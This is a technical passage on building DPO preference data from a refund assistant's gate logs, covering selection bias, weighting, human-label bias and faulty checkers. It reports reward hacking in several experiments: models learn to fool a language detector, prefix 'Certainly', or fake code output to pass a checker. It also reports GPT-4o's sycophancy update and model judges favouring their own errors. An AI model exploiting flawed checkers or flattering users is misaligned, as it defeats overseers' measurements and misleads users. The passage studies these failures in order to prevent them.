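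*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the difference in symbols. The researcher wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given the recorded facts, but the data provide $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, where $D=1$ means that someone made the decision that revealed the outcome. In the shop, the gate gives every order a verdict, but only passed orders reach customers and can lead to a dispute, so the log contains no customer outcomes for the 2,000 blocked orders.

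Lenders have the same difficulty, because they see repayments only from applicants they approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing a lending model on approved applicants gives systematically wrong estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Lenders have long used methods called reject inference, which estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add those estimates to the data. The result depends on how good the estimates are, and lenders usually have no repayments to check them against.

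In medicine, the corresponding problem is verification bias. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a screening test flags 80 of them. Doctors then biopsy everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative. They would find the 80 flagged cases and, on average, two of the 20 missed ones. The test would seem to catch 98% of cases (80 out of 82), when it actually catches 80%. The shop would make the same mistake if it had people review every blocked order but hardly any passed ones.

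### Weighting by the inverse propensity

The medical error is easy to correct if the doctors chose the 10% at random. Each case they found among the negative results stands for ten, so the two cases count as 20 and the estimate returns to 80%. This is inverse-propensity weighting. For $N$ runs, let $R_i$ be 1 if run $i$ has a usable label and 0 otherwise, let $e_i$ be its propensity, and let $f_i$ be the quantity to average, such as the training loss:

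$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{e_i}\,f_i$$

A run with a propensity of 0.1 appears one time in ten and gets a weight of 10 when it does, so its average contribution is the same as if it always appeared with a weight of 1.

In the three-attempt example, the propensities are about 0.050 for easy emails, 0.375 for medium ones and 0.093 for hard ones. Weighting each pair's DPO loss by the inverse of its propensity, about 20, 2.7 and 10.8, makes the pairs match the mix of emails in the original traffic. The shop may not want this, since 90% of the total weight would then go to emails that the assistant already handles well. To match the blocked first attempts instead, the shop can weight each pair by the inverse of the chance that a later attempt passes once the first has failed. The weights are then about 1.0, 1.3 and 10.3, and hard emails get 18% of the total weight.

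Both sets of weights depend heavily on the 19 hard pairs, and a single bad pair would count more than ten times. The shop could cap the weights to reduce this noise, but that would bring back some of the selection bias.

If a propensity is zero, the method fails completely. If the shop reviews only orders above £200, for example, no order for a £40 kettle enters the reviewed data, so there is nothing to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that zero propensities are common when people make the selection, because the clearest cases always get the same decision. Some defendants, for instance, may not be eligible for bail.

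De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome was known only if a call worker had decided to investigate. For calls with an estimated chance of investigation below 5%, the researchers treated the workers' decision as the true label. This made little difference to overall accuracy on the real data. They then built a partly artificial version of the data in which confident decisions not to investigate were always correct. On that version, a model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on those cases, and the usual test on observed outcomes did not reveal the problem.

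The shop could do something similar and accept the gate's verdict wherever it almost always blocks. This is reasonable for malformed orders. But a rule that wrongly blocks every refund with a delivery charge is just as consistent, and the method would turn that rule's mistakes into trusted labels.

The weights also have to account for whatever influenced the selection. *Weighting for External Validity* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) explains that reweighting solves the problem when the sample and the population differ only in recorded variables, but that they often differ in unrecorded ones too. If reviewers tend to pick emails that sound suspicious and the log doesn't record tone, weights based on price will not fix the bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible answers when a decision-maker used information missing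 from the data. To get a single answer, it assumes that the recorded variables explain the selection and that every case had a real chance of being labeled.

### Randomised review and offline sampling

The easiest way to know an order's propensity, meaning its probability of being reviewed, is to set it in advance. If the shop's software picks the 2% of ordinary orders for review at random, before anyone reads them, no hidden factor can affect which orders are picked, and the largest inverse-propensity weight is 1/0.02 = 50.

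A court has to free a defendant to learn whether that person will return, but a reviewer can judge a blocked refund order without the shop releasing it, as long as the order's quality is clear from the email and the shop's records. The shop still won't know whether the customer would have complained.

Sampling new orders offline also lets the shop control the selection, as long as it draws the emails at random. With five orders per email and the pass probabilities from the three-attempt example, the chance of at least one pass and one block is about 23% for easy and hard emails and 94% for medium ones. If the shop sampled all 10,000 emails, it would get about 45 pairs from hard emails instead of 19.

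The shop can also take more samples where the assistant keeps failing. With 20 orders per hard email, the chance of a pair rises to about 64%, giving roughly 128 pairs from the 200 emails. A person can write the correct order for the rest. Every email the shop draws stays in the records even if it yields no pair, so the shop can see which kinds are missing. Sampling can't add kinds of email that no customer has sent, so the shop would have to write those itself.

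### ImplicitRM and feedback that people choose to give

Some production signals show approval but never clear disapproval. A user who copies a chatbot's answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have been satisfied just by reading it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model from such signals.

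The method assumes that people copy an answer only if they like it and are also in the habit of acting on that kind of answer. This gives four groups:

| Group | Likes the answer | Would act on it | Copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Only the first group is visible in the log. For an answer that nobody copied, ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each of the other three groups. Suppose the model currently gives an answer an 80% chance of being good and a 50% chance of prompting action. Without a copy, the probability that the answer is good but the user is passive is

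$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

so the answer counts mostly as a good example, despite the lack of a copy. ImplicitRM alternates between updating these probabilities and training two small networks, one for quality and one for the tendency to act.

The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the true labels that each model's scores explain, on three test sets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
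|---|---|---|---|
| No copy counts as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. It treated every uncopied answer as bad, and weighting cannot correct wrong labels. ImplicitRM had the best $R^2$ throughout, although SelectMix had a smaller average error on the first two datasets. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. Its score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.926 with ImplicitRM and 0.838 with the uncorrected reward model.

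Wang and colleagues simulated all the feedback in these tests by taking datasets with explicit ratings, reducing each rating to good or bad, and hiding many of the good labels at random. The method also assumes that users never copy an answer to complain about it, but real users might. A more basic problem is that the log records only how often people copy an answer. A 40% copy rate fits an 80% chance that an answer is good and a 50% chance that a user copies a good answer, but it fits a 50% chance of the first and an 80% chance of the second equally well. Separating the two requires assumptions that the data can't confirm.

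A gate with explicit blocks doesn't need this method, but the shop's customer disputes have a similar gap. A dispute suggests that a refund was wrong, but the lack of one proves little, because few customers will report an excessive refund, such as £400 for a £40 kettle.

### Adoption and preference at Airbnb

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb that collected both kinds of judgment on the same cases. It involved 40 customer-support agents and more than 5,000 cases. For each customer message, the system showed the agent two suggested replies in random order. The agent marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they adopted a reply, and explained why. Agents also rated the company documents behind the replies and listed any that were missing.

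The judgments sometimes conflicted. An agent might prefer one reply but send the other, or reject a reply for its formatting and then use the same formatting. Reviewers looked for such conflicts. The agreement score was 0.832 for preferences and 0.775 for adoption.

Zhao and colleagues then used ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, to train reply models on different selections of the data. The citation score measures how much the sources the model cited overlap with the sources people cited.

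| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone produced the most helpful replies but worse citations. Keeping only the cases with adopted replies raised the citation score above the baseline but lost two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. Agents plausibly compared replies partly on how they read, but checked the facts more carefully before sending one to a customer.

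The experiment can't confirm this because Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on adoption decisions alone. The adoption filter also reduced the amount of data, and they did not compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size. The results still suggest that a team with both kinds of judgment should use the gate to select acceptable responses, then use human preferences to choose among them.

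In the main comparison, helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713 and the rate at which agents adopted replies rose by 4.5%. Older data that staff had labelled offline brought helpfulness to 0.691, about 60% of the helpfulness gain. The rest could have come from the new labels, the fresher cases or the better labelling tool. Zhao and colleagues plan to make the labelling optional, which would introduce selection bias, and they leave inverse-propensity weighting for future work.

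### Labels that disappear when confident cases skip review

The logistics system in *Trace2Policy* gets its labels as a by-product of normal work. It recommends a decision on each appeal, and a human auditor makes the final one. During a 22-day deployment, auditors reviewed all 3,349 cases, so every case received a label. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually skip human review as accuracy improves.

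Their own data show the risk of skipping review when the system reports high confidence. On a separate test of 139 cases, the system was right in 103 and wrong in 36. It reported high confidence in 72 of the correct cases and 23 of the wrong ones. If those 95 cases had skipped review, nearly two-thirds of the errors would have gone unseen. The error rate would have been 24% among the skipped cases and 30% among the reviewed ones, so the confidence score barely separated correct decisions from wrong ones.

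Skipping review of confident cases also sets their propensity to zero. Later training data would contain only cases where the system had doubts, and no weighting could recover the others. Continuing to review a random 10% of confident cases, and giving each a weight of ten, would avoid this. It would also show whether the confidence score had become more reliable.

Even when people review every output, their labels may not be independent of the system's recommendation. The auditors saw that recommendation before they decided, and people tend to accept an answer already in front of them. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures and recommend a study in which auditors decide before seeing the recommendation. The shop's human approvers are in the same position when they see a completed refund order. Showing reviewers two replies in random order, as at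 Airbnb, gives them no default answer to accept.

### Biases in human labels

Human preferences cover much more than a gate does, but people also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset. The labels favoured the response formatted as a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one was, and the response with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. These figures don't prove bias by themselves, because the structured responses may also have been better.

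Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content similar. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, they slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices. For reward models trained on preference data, the correlation was +0.36. People chose the flattering response about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

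A modest tendency in human labels can become a strong one in a model that learns from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated response was rejected. This lowered the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The shop could test for the same effect by checking whether its chosen responses are consistently longer, more structured or more apologetic than its rejected ones.

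An advantage of simple gates, such as a rule that checks the refund amount, is that flattery doesn't affect them. It can affect a model judge, possibly more than it affects a person.

User approval carries an even greater risk, because the person giving the rating may benefit from a bad answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

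Before the update's release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update within days. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to reveal that this signal was the problem. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

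Customer ratings would mislead the shop in the same way. Most customers would give a high rating to a £400 refund for a broken £40 kettle, so an assistant trained on their ratings could learn to refund too much. The shop can still use ratings to choose between two refund orders that give the correct amount but are worded differently.

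## What happens when the gate's errors enter training

When verdicts become preference pairs, false passes end up among the chosen responses and false blocks among the rejected ones. In the shop's log, 5% of the passed orders are bad and 20% of the blocked orders are good. If the shop draws one passed and one blocked order independently of each other, the pair falls into one of four groups:

| Chosen (passed) | Rejected (blocked) | Calculation | Share of pairs |
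|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 0.95 × 0.80 | 76% |
| Good | Good | 0.95 × 0.20 | 19% |
| Bad | Bad | 0.05 × 0.80 | 4% |
| Bad | Good | 0.05 × 0.20 | 1% |

The gate got 8% of its verdicts wrong, but only 1% of the pairs are reversed, because a reversal requires a false pass and a false block in the same pair. Another 23% of pairs contain no true difference in quality.

One kind of mistake probably does more harm than the other. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes, from theory and experiments on several tasks, that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. If that holds for refunds, the 5% of chosen responses that are bad could do more harm than the 20% of rejected responses that are good.

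### Pairs with no real difference

Suppose the assistant wrote two correct £40 refunds for the cracked kettle, and the gate passed one and blocked the other. DPO will still make the passed refund more likely and the blocked one less likely. What the assistant learns depends on why the gate treated them differently.

If a reviewer clicked the wrong button, nothing in the text predicts which order passed, so the effects of many such pairs on training roughly cancel. But if a model judge tends to block good orders with short reasons, the chosen response is always the longer one in the pairs those errors create. In 1,000 pairs with the proportions above, if length affects the verdict only when both orders are good, the chosen response is longer in all 190 pairs of good orders and in half of the other 810, for a total of 595. Fine-tuning can then reduce the loss by making the assistant write longer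 reasons, although no customer or manager asked for them.

According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which summarises a 2026 analysis by Moya and colleagues, DPO picks up an irrelevant feature in two ways. The feature may be more common in chosen responses on average, like length in this example. It may also correlate with real quality, so that training partly rewards the feature along with the quality. Both depend only on where the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same gate doesn't help. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds that the model learns an average difference in style from the first training step.

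Moya and colleagues found that adding ties to the training data could reduce the problem. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways, with the winner picked at random. The shop's 190 pairs of good orders look like these ties, except that the gate picked the winner. If the gate picked by length, training on these pairs strengthens the model's reliance on length, which random ties would weaken.

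There is some direct evidence that these differences reach the trained model. *DCRM* compared the features that separated chosen from rejected responses with the features that changed in the model's outputs after training, and found similar distributions for both relevant and irrelevant features. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. With the same prompts and quality gap, these pairs trained a model less well than pairs from a varied pool of models ranked by a judge. The paper attributes this to the many consistent differences between any two models that are unrelated to quality. A gate with consistent biases could create similar differences between the chosen and rejected responses in the shop's pairs.

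### Errors that cluster by input

The 76% figure assumes that the two orders in a pair are independent, but in a usable pair both answer the same email. If the gate's errors or the assistant's mistakes cluster in certain emails, the same log can produce a very different set of pairs.

The assistant's ability matters even when the gate is equally accurate on every email. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of passed outputs that are bad:

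$$\Psi(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that are good and $\epsilon$ is the share of bad outputs that the gate passes. The formula leaves out good outputs that the gate blocks. With $\epsilon$ at 20%, as in the shop, about 5% of passed orders are bad when the assistant is right 80% of the time, 44% when it is right 20% of the time, and 79% when it is right 5% of the time. Taking many fresh samples for hard emails helps to find one that passes, but it can also fill the chosen side with bad orders.

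The table shows four ways the shop's log could have arisen. Each has 8,000 passes and 2,000 blocks, with 400 false passes and 400 false blocks. The shop makes one pair for each blocked order that can be matched with a passed order from the same kind of email.

| How the errors are spread | Right order | Two good | Two bad | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all emails | 76% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
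| The assistant often fails on some emails | 51% | 19% | 29% | 1% |
| False blocks fall only where nothing passes | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| One rule contradicts the right answer | 77% | 0% | 3% | 20% |

In the second row, the assistant gets 95% of orders right on 8,000 emails and 20% right on the other 2,000. The gate's error rates are the same for both groups, but 46% of the passed orders in the harder group are bad. Nearly half of all pairs now have no true difference in quality.

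In the third row, all 400 false blocks come from emails for which the gate blocks every output. These emails yield no pairs, so the false blocks don't enter DPO training. The remaining pairs are cleaner than in any other row, but the assistant learns nothing about that kind of email.

The last row uses the faulty rule from earlier, which compares each refund with the price before delivery charges. Suppose 500 emails call for a refund that includes delivery. The assistant gets 400 of them right, and the rule blocks all 400. In the other 100, the assistant leaves out the delivery charge and the rule accepts the refund. Every pair from these emails is therefore reversed. For a £60 lamp with £5 delivery, the chosen response refunds £60 and the rejected response refunds the correct £65.

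Retries are especially likely to produce such pairs, because a message that the refund exceeds the price prompts the assistant to remove the delivery charge. If the shop instead sampled five new orders per email and kept at most one pair from each email, only about 6% of its pairs would be reversed, since few emails involve delivery. But every pair about delivery would still train the assistant to refund the wrong amount.

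Errors cluster in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker blocked 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. In another study, errors on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of that.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that depends only on whether the output is good or bad. A reviewer who misclicks one time in 20 makes random errors. A systematic error depends on something else in the input or output, such as a delivery charge or a particular word.

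For preference pairs, the distinction has a simple consequence. If the gate's errors are random, correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones by the same ratio on every email, no matter how often the assistant fails:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.05} = 76$$

The top of the fraction is the chance of passing a good order times the chance of blocking a bad one. The bottom is the chance of passing a bad order times the chance of blocking a good one. Harder emails produce more pairs with no true difference, but the ratio of correct to reversed pairs stays at 76 to 1. Only a systematic error can make reversed pairs outnumber correct ones on some emails, as the delivery rule does.

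Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, works out the effect on the DPO gradient. At the start of training, a reversed pair pushes the model exactly as hard as the correct pair would, in the opposite direction. If each pair has the same random chance $\rho$ of being reversed, the average push is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = (1 - 2\rho)\,g^*$$

where $g^*$ is the push from correct pairs. With 10% of pairs reversed, training goes in the same direction at 80% of the strength. Structured errors can also turn the gradient in a new direction.

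Reversed pairs gain influence as training proceeds. Once the model has separated a pair's two log-ratios by $\Delta$ in the correct order, a reversed copy of the pair produces a gradient $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as large as the correct copy does. In the kettle example, with β = 0.1 and a gap of 4, the gradient is about 1.5 times as large; at a gap of 50, it would be about 148 times as large.

Experiments that reverse preference labels at random suggest that DPO tolerates a fair number of reversals. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO model's win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%, compared with 47.7% before preference training. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a larger effect. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell from 63.6%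 with no added reversals to 55.2% with 40% reversed. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Because both experiments reversed labels at random, they provide little evidence about a gate that consistently makes the same kinds of errors.

### Two experiments with faulty checkers

Most of the evidence on faulty checkers comes from online reinforcement learning, not DPO. At each step of a typical experiment, the model writes several new answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

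Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, using unit tests as the checker. For a random share of problems, they reversed the test results for all 16 of the model's answers. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems with the correct tests. Late in training, the model scored 0.890 with no reversals. Reversing the results for up to 20% of problems lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing them for 30% lowered it by 2.0. The margins of error were wider than those differences, so the true losses could be larger. Performance fell sharply when more than 30% of problems had reversed results.

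The researchers also varied the rates of false passes and false blocks separately, from 5% to 50%. These were the best scores at the corners of the grid:

| | 5% false passes | 50% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false blocks | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| 50% false blocks | 0.896 | 0.781 |

The 0.781 may overstate how useful a checker that is wrong half the time can be. Every setting used the same single random seed, so small differences in the grid could be due to chance. The researchers also left intact a fixed penalty for answers without a properly marked code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers even when the test results were useless. Before training, it often failed to finish them.

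The grid also can't show whether false passes or false blocks are worse. When the experiment introduced only one kind of error for a problem, every answer that received a test score got the same score, so training had no differences in correctness to learn from, whichever kind of error it was.

Even within this experiment, the outcome depended on more than the error rate. With 10% of results reversed, the final score was 0.883 when the reversals affected whole groups of answers, 0.863 when they affected single answers and 0.852 when they affected single tests. Replacing the tests with a model judge had a larger effect. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. During training with the smaller judge, the model's score from the judge kept rising while its true score declined. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct answers, but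 the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. These were also single runs.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built systematic errors into a checker. They trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, where they could always calculate the true answer. Random errors delayed learning without greatly changing the final result, and so did most systematic false blocks. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at the sums.

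Systematic false passes did more damage. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program followed by an invented result, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The two words had different effects because answers that begin with "Certainly" mostly contain sound working, while the code-like answers replaced the working.

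In another test by Egashira and colleagues, a checker with fewer initial false passes led to worse training results, especially for the larger model. The original checker accepted wrong answers close to the true sum, whether too high or too low. The new one accepted only those on one side, which halved the accepted range. Errors on one side appear to push the model steadily away from the true answer, whereas errors on both sides partly cancel out.

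The shop could easily build such a gate. A rule that passed any refund from the correct amount up to £5 above it would make fewer false passes than one that allowed £5 either way, but all its false passes would be overpayments.

### Which errors a model can exploit

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether a faulty checker is good enough. Gupta and Joshi argue that the experiments studied different kinds of error. In their survey, the structure of the errors determines the kind of damage, and the error rate determines the amount. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false passes that a model can learn to trigger may stop the model from improving or ruin it, even if they are rare at first.

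Some systematic errors lie between these extremes because the model can't learn to exploit them. For example, incomplete test suites inflated one model's training score by about 8 points but had almost no effect on its accuracy elsewhere, and false passes didn't increase over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys do more harm. In an experiment included in the survey, Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

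This account fits most of the published results, but not all. One Llama model collapsed with only 30% random reversals, and random errors can lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The survey found audits of checkers for agents but no studies that train a model with them, so a refund assistant is well outside what researchers have tested.

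### Checkers that block everything and models that approve their own mistakes

If systematic errors matter most, the shop needs to know where they are likely to occur. One recent study found a heavy concentration of false blocks, and another found a heavy concentration of false passes.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, including tool calls, customer-service cases and software fixes. They then ran each checker on hidden valid and invalid solutions. The models' checkers rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. For the nine models with detailed records, 88–96% of the rejections of valid solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task.

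One checker for a banking task had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup. It blocked all nine valid solutions because they used the lookup. The model that wrote the checker had tested it on a solution without the lookup, and the checker never passed even that one. In other cases, a model tested its checker only on solutions that shared the checker's mistaken assumption, so the checker passed its tests.

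A shop that has a language model write its refund rules should therefore look for kinds of email where nothing ever passes. In DPO, the pairs for these emails would be missing with no sign of an error, as in the third row of the earlier table. The effect would be worse in KTO and BCO, which would train on every correct order in such a group as a bad example.

Model judges can also make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether an answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. They also judged one another's wrong answers without knowing who had written them, and all six favoured their own. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds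 of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own mistakes. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70–90% of its own.

Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because the new answer matched the original error 79.0% of the time. Medical images are hard to read, and the same study found that false acceptance was much less common on general image questions. Refund orders may be easier to judge. Still, a shop that uses one model as both assistant and judge risks accepting the mistakes it makes most consistently. DPO would then train on those mistakes as chosen responses and make them more common.

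### What carries over to DPO on a fixed log

Unlike the training in these experiments, DPO on a fixed log can't discover new errors in the gate during a round of training. Egashira and colleagues saw false passes rise from a minority of wrong answers to nearly all of them by about step 50, because the checker kept rewarding each new batch. The shop's log contains the same 400 false passes throughout training. A word that appears in none of the logged orders can't gain an advantage, even if it would fool the gate every time. A sudden collapse like the one with "python" is therefore less likely in a single round.

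Training passes the direction of the gate's errors on to the model. If the gate passes overpayments and blocks underpayments, DPO will make overpayments more likely, possibly even on emails unlike any in the log. A low error rate does not prevent this if most of the errors on one kind of email are in the same direction.

DPO on a fixed log also lacks the new verdicts that online training provides. The model that learned to answer in Chinese found a way around the false blocks because the checker scored its new attempts. Without new verdicts, DPO keeps training the assistant against correct orders that the gate blocked by mistake. Training on logs may also tolerate fewer errors than Plesner and colleagues found, because they drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, which lets errors average out. A log repeats the same wrong verdict on every pass through the data.

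The log may also contain the results of an earlier search, because an assistant that retries until an order passes is in effect searching for the gate's errors. If it writes three bad orders in a row and the gate passes each with an independent chance of 20%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An assistant previously trained on the same gate's verdicts may already have learned to write bad orders that pass. Generating fresh samples between training rounds repeats this search more slowly, so errors can build up from one round to the next.

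Training a model against a checker can also make the checker less useful. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) reports an experiment in which one checker's score for telling successes from failures fell from 0.80 to 0.51 after DPO (0.5 is chance). The score fell because the model had largely stopped making the mistakes the checker could detect.

### DPO trained on a judge's mistakes

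Lin directly tested how a judge's errors affect DPO. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each wrote four answers to each question about an image, and one of two Gemini models scored the answers without seeing the correct one. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For comparison, Lin built pairs using the correct answers. The table shows the change in accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects, averaged over the six combinations of model and judge.

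| Pairs ordered by | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | +3.5 points | −1.4 points |
| The correct answers | +6.7 points | +0.8 points |

Training on the judge's pairs appeared to help on the training questions but slightly hurt performance on new ones. But on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, one of the same combinations gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on held-out ones. A gate that produces good training data for kettle refunds may therefore produce bad data for another task.

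Most of the errors in these pairs were pairings of two wrong answers rather than reversals. In one combination with 230 pairs, the chosen response was correct in only 41%, and 12% of the pairs were reversed. The remaining 47% must have paired two wrong answers, far more than the shop's 4%. The model often wrote no correct answer in its four attempts, so the judge could only choose between wrong ones.

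Lin also compared the directions of the gradients in another combination, where 15% of the pairs were reversed. The gradient from correct pairs pointed partly towards better performance on the held-out questions, with a cosine of 0.31, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The gradient from the judge's pairs pointed slightly away, with a cosine of −0.13. If random reversals had been the only problem, Lin's simplified formula would predict a gradient in the same direction as the one from correct pairs, but about 70% as strong. The change of direction suggests that the judge's errors had a pattern.

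The held-out set had only 200 questions, so a drop of 1.4 points is about three questions. The two larger models had only one reported run each. Even correct pairs helped little on the held-out questions, so the judge's errors explain only part of the poor result.

Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) include both random label reversals and label errors that depend on the responses' features. Plain DPO's relative error was higher than that of the paper's corrected method by 0.25 with random reversals and by 0.14 with feature-dependent errors. These differences don't show which kind of error did more damage overall, but they suggest that feature-dependent errors aren't necessarily worse than random ones.

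In Lin's experiment, keeping only pairs whose chosen response the judge scored at least 0.9 changed the average held-out result from a 1.4-point drop to a 1.0-point gain. It also raised the share of correct chosen responses in all six combinations, from a range of 31–78% to 49–83%.

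## Measuring and correcting the gate's errors

Lin could count the judge's mistakes because every question had a known answer. The shop doesn't have correct answers for its 10,000 emails, so people have to judge a sample of its refund orders. The shop can use that sample to estimate how often the gate is wrong and on which kinds of email, and then decide which repairs are worth making.

### Drawing and judging the audit sample

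The audit works as follows:

1. Draw 200 runs at random from the 8,000 passed ones and 200 from the 2,000 blocked ones. A single draw of 400 from the whole log would contain only about 80 blocked orders.
2. Remove the verdicts and the gate's messages, then shuffle the 400 orders together. A reviewer who receives a batch of blocked orders can guess the verdict.
3. Give reviewers the email, the order details and the refund policy. Have two people separately judge each order good or bad, and a third settle any disagreement.
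4. Record what is wrong with each bad order (such as the amount or the reason) and what kind of request each email makes.
5. Rejoin the verdicts to the orders and count the errors.

Suppose the reviewers find 10 bad orders among the 200 passed ones and 40 good orders among the 200 blocked ones. The estimates are 5% and 20%. The Wilson interval gives a range for each, and it works well even when the count is small. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, the 95% interval is

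$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This gives 2.7–9.0% for bad orders among the passed ones and 15.0–26.1% for good orders among the blocked ones.

These percentages describe the log. Applied to the full totals, they give the 400 false passes and 400 false blocks in the earlier table. The gate therefore passes 7,600 of 8,000 good orders (95%) and 400 of 2,000 bad ones (20%).

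The approximate 95% ranges are 93–96% for good orders and 12–31% for bad ones. The range for bad orders is wide because the reviewers found only 10 of them among the passed orders. If the shop audited 800 passed orders and found the same share of bad ones, that range would narrow to about 16–25%.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most where true errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly called 2% of good orders bad, they would add about four orders to the 10 and raise the estimate from 5% to 7%. Rechecking only the orders on which the reviewers and the gate disagree would make the gate look better than it is, because it would correct only the reviewer mistakes that count against the gate.

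#### Errors by kind of request

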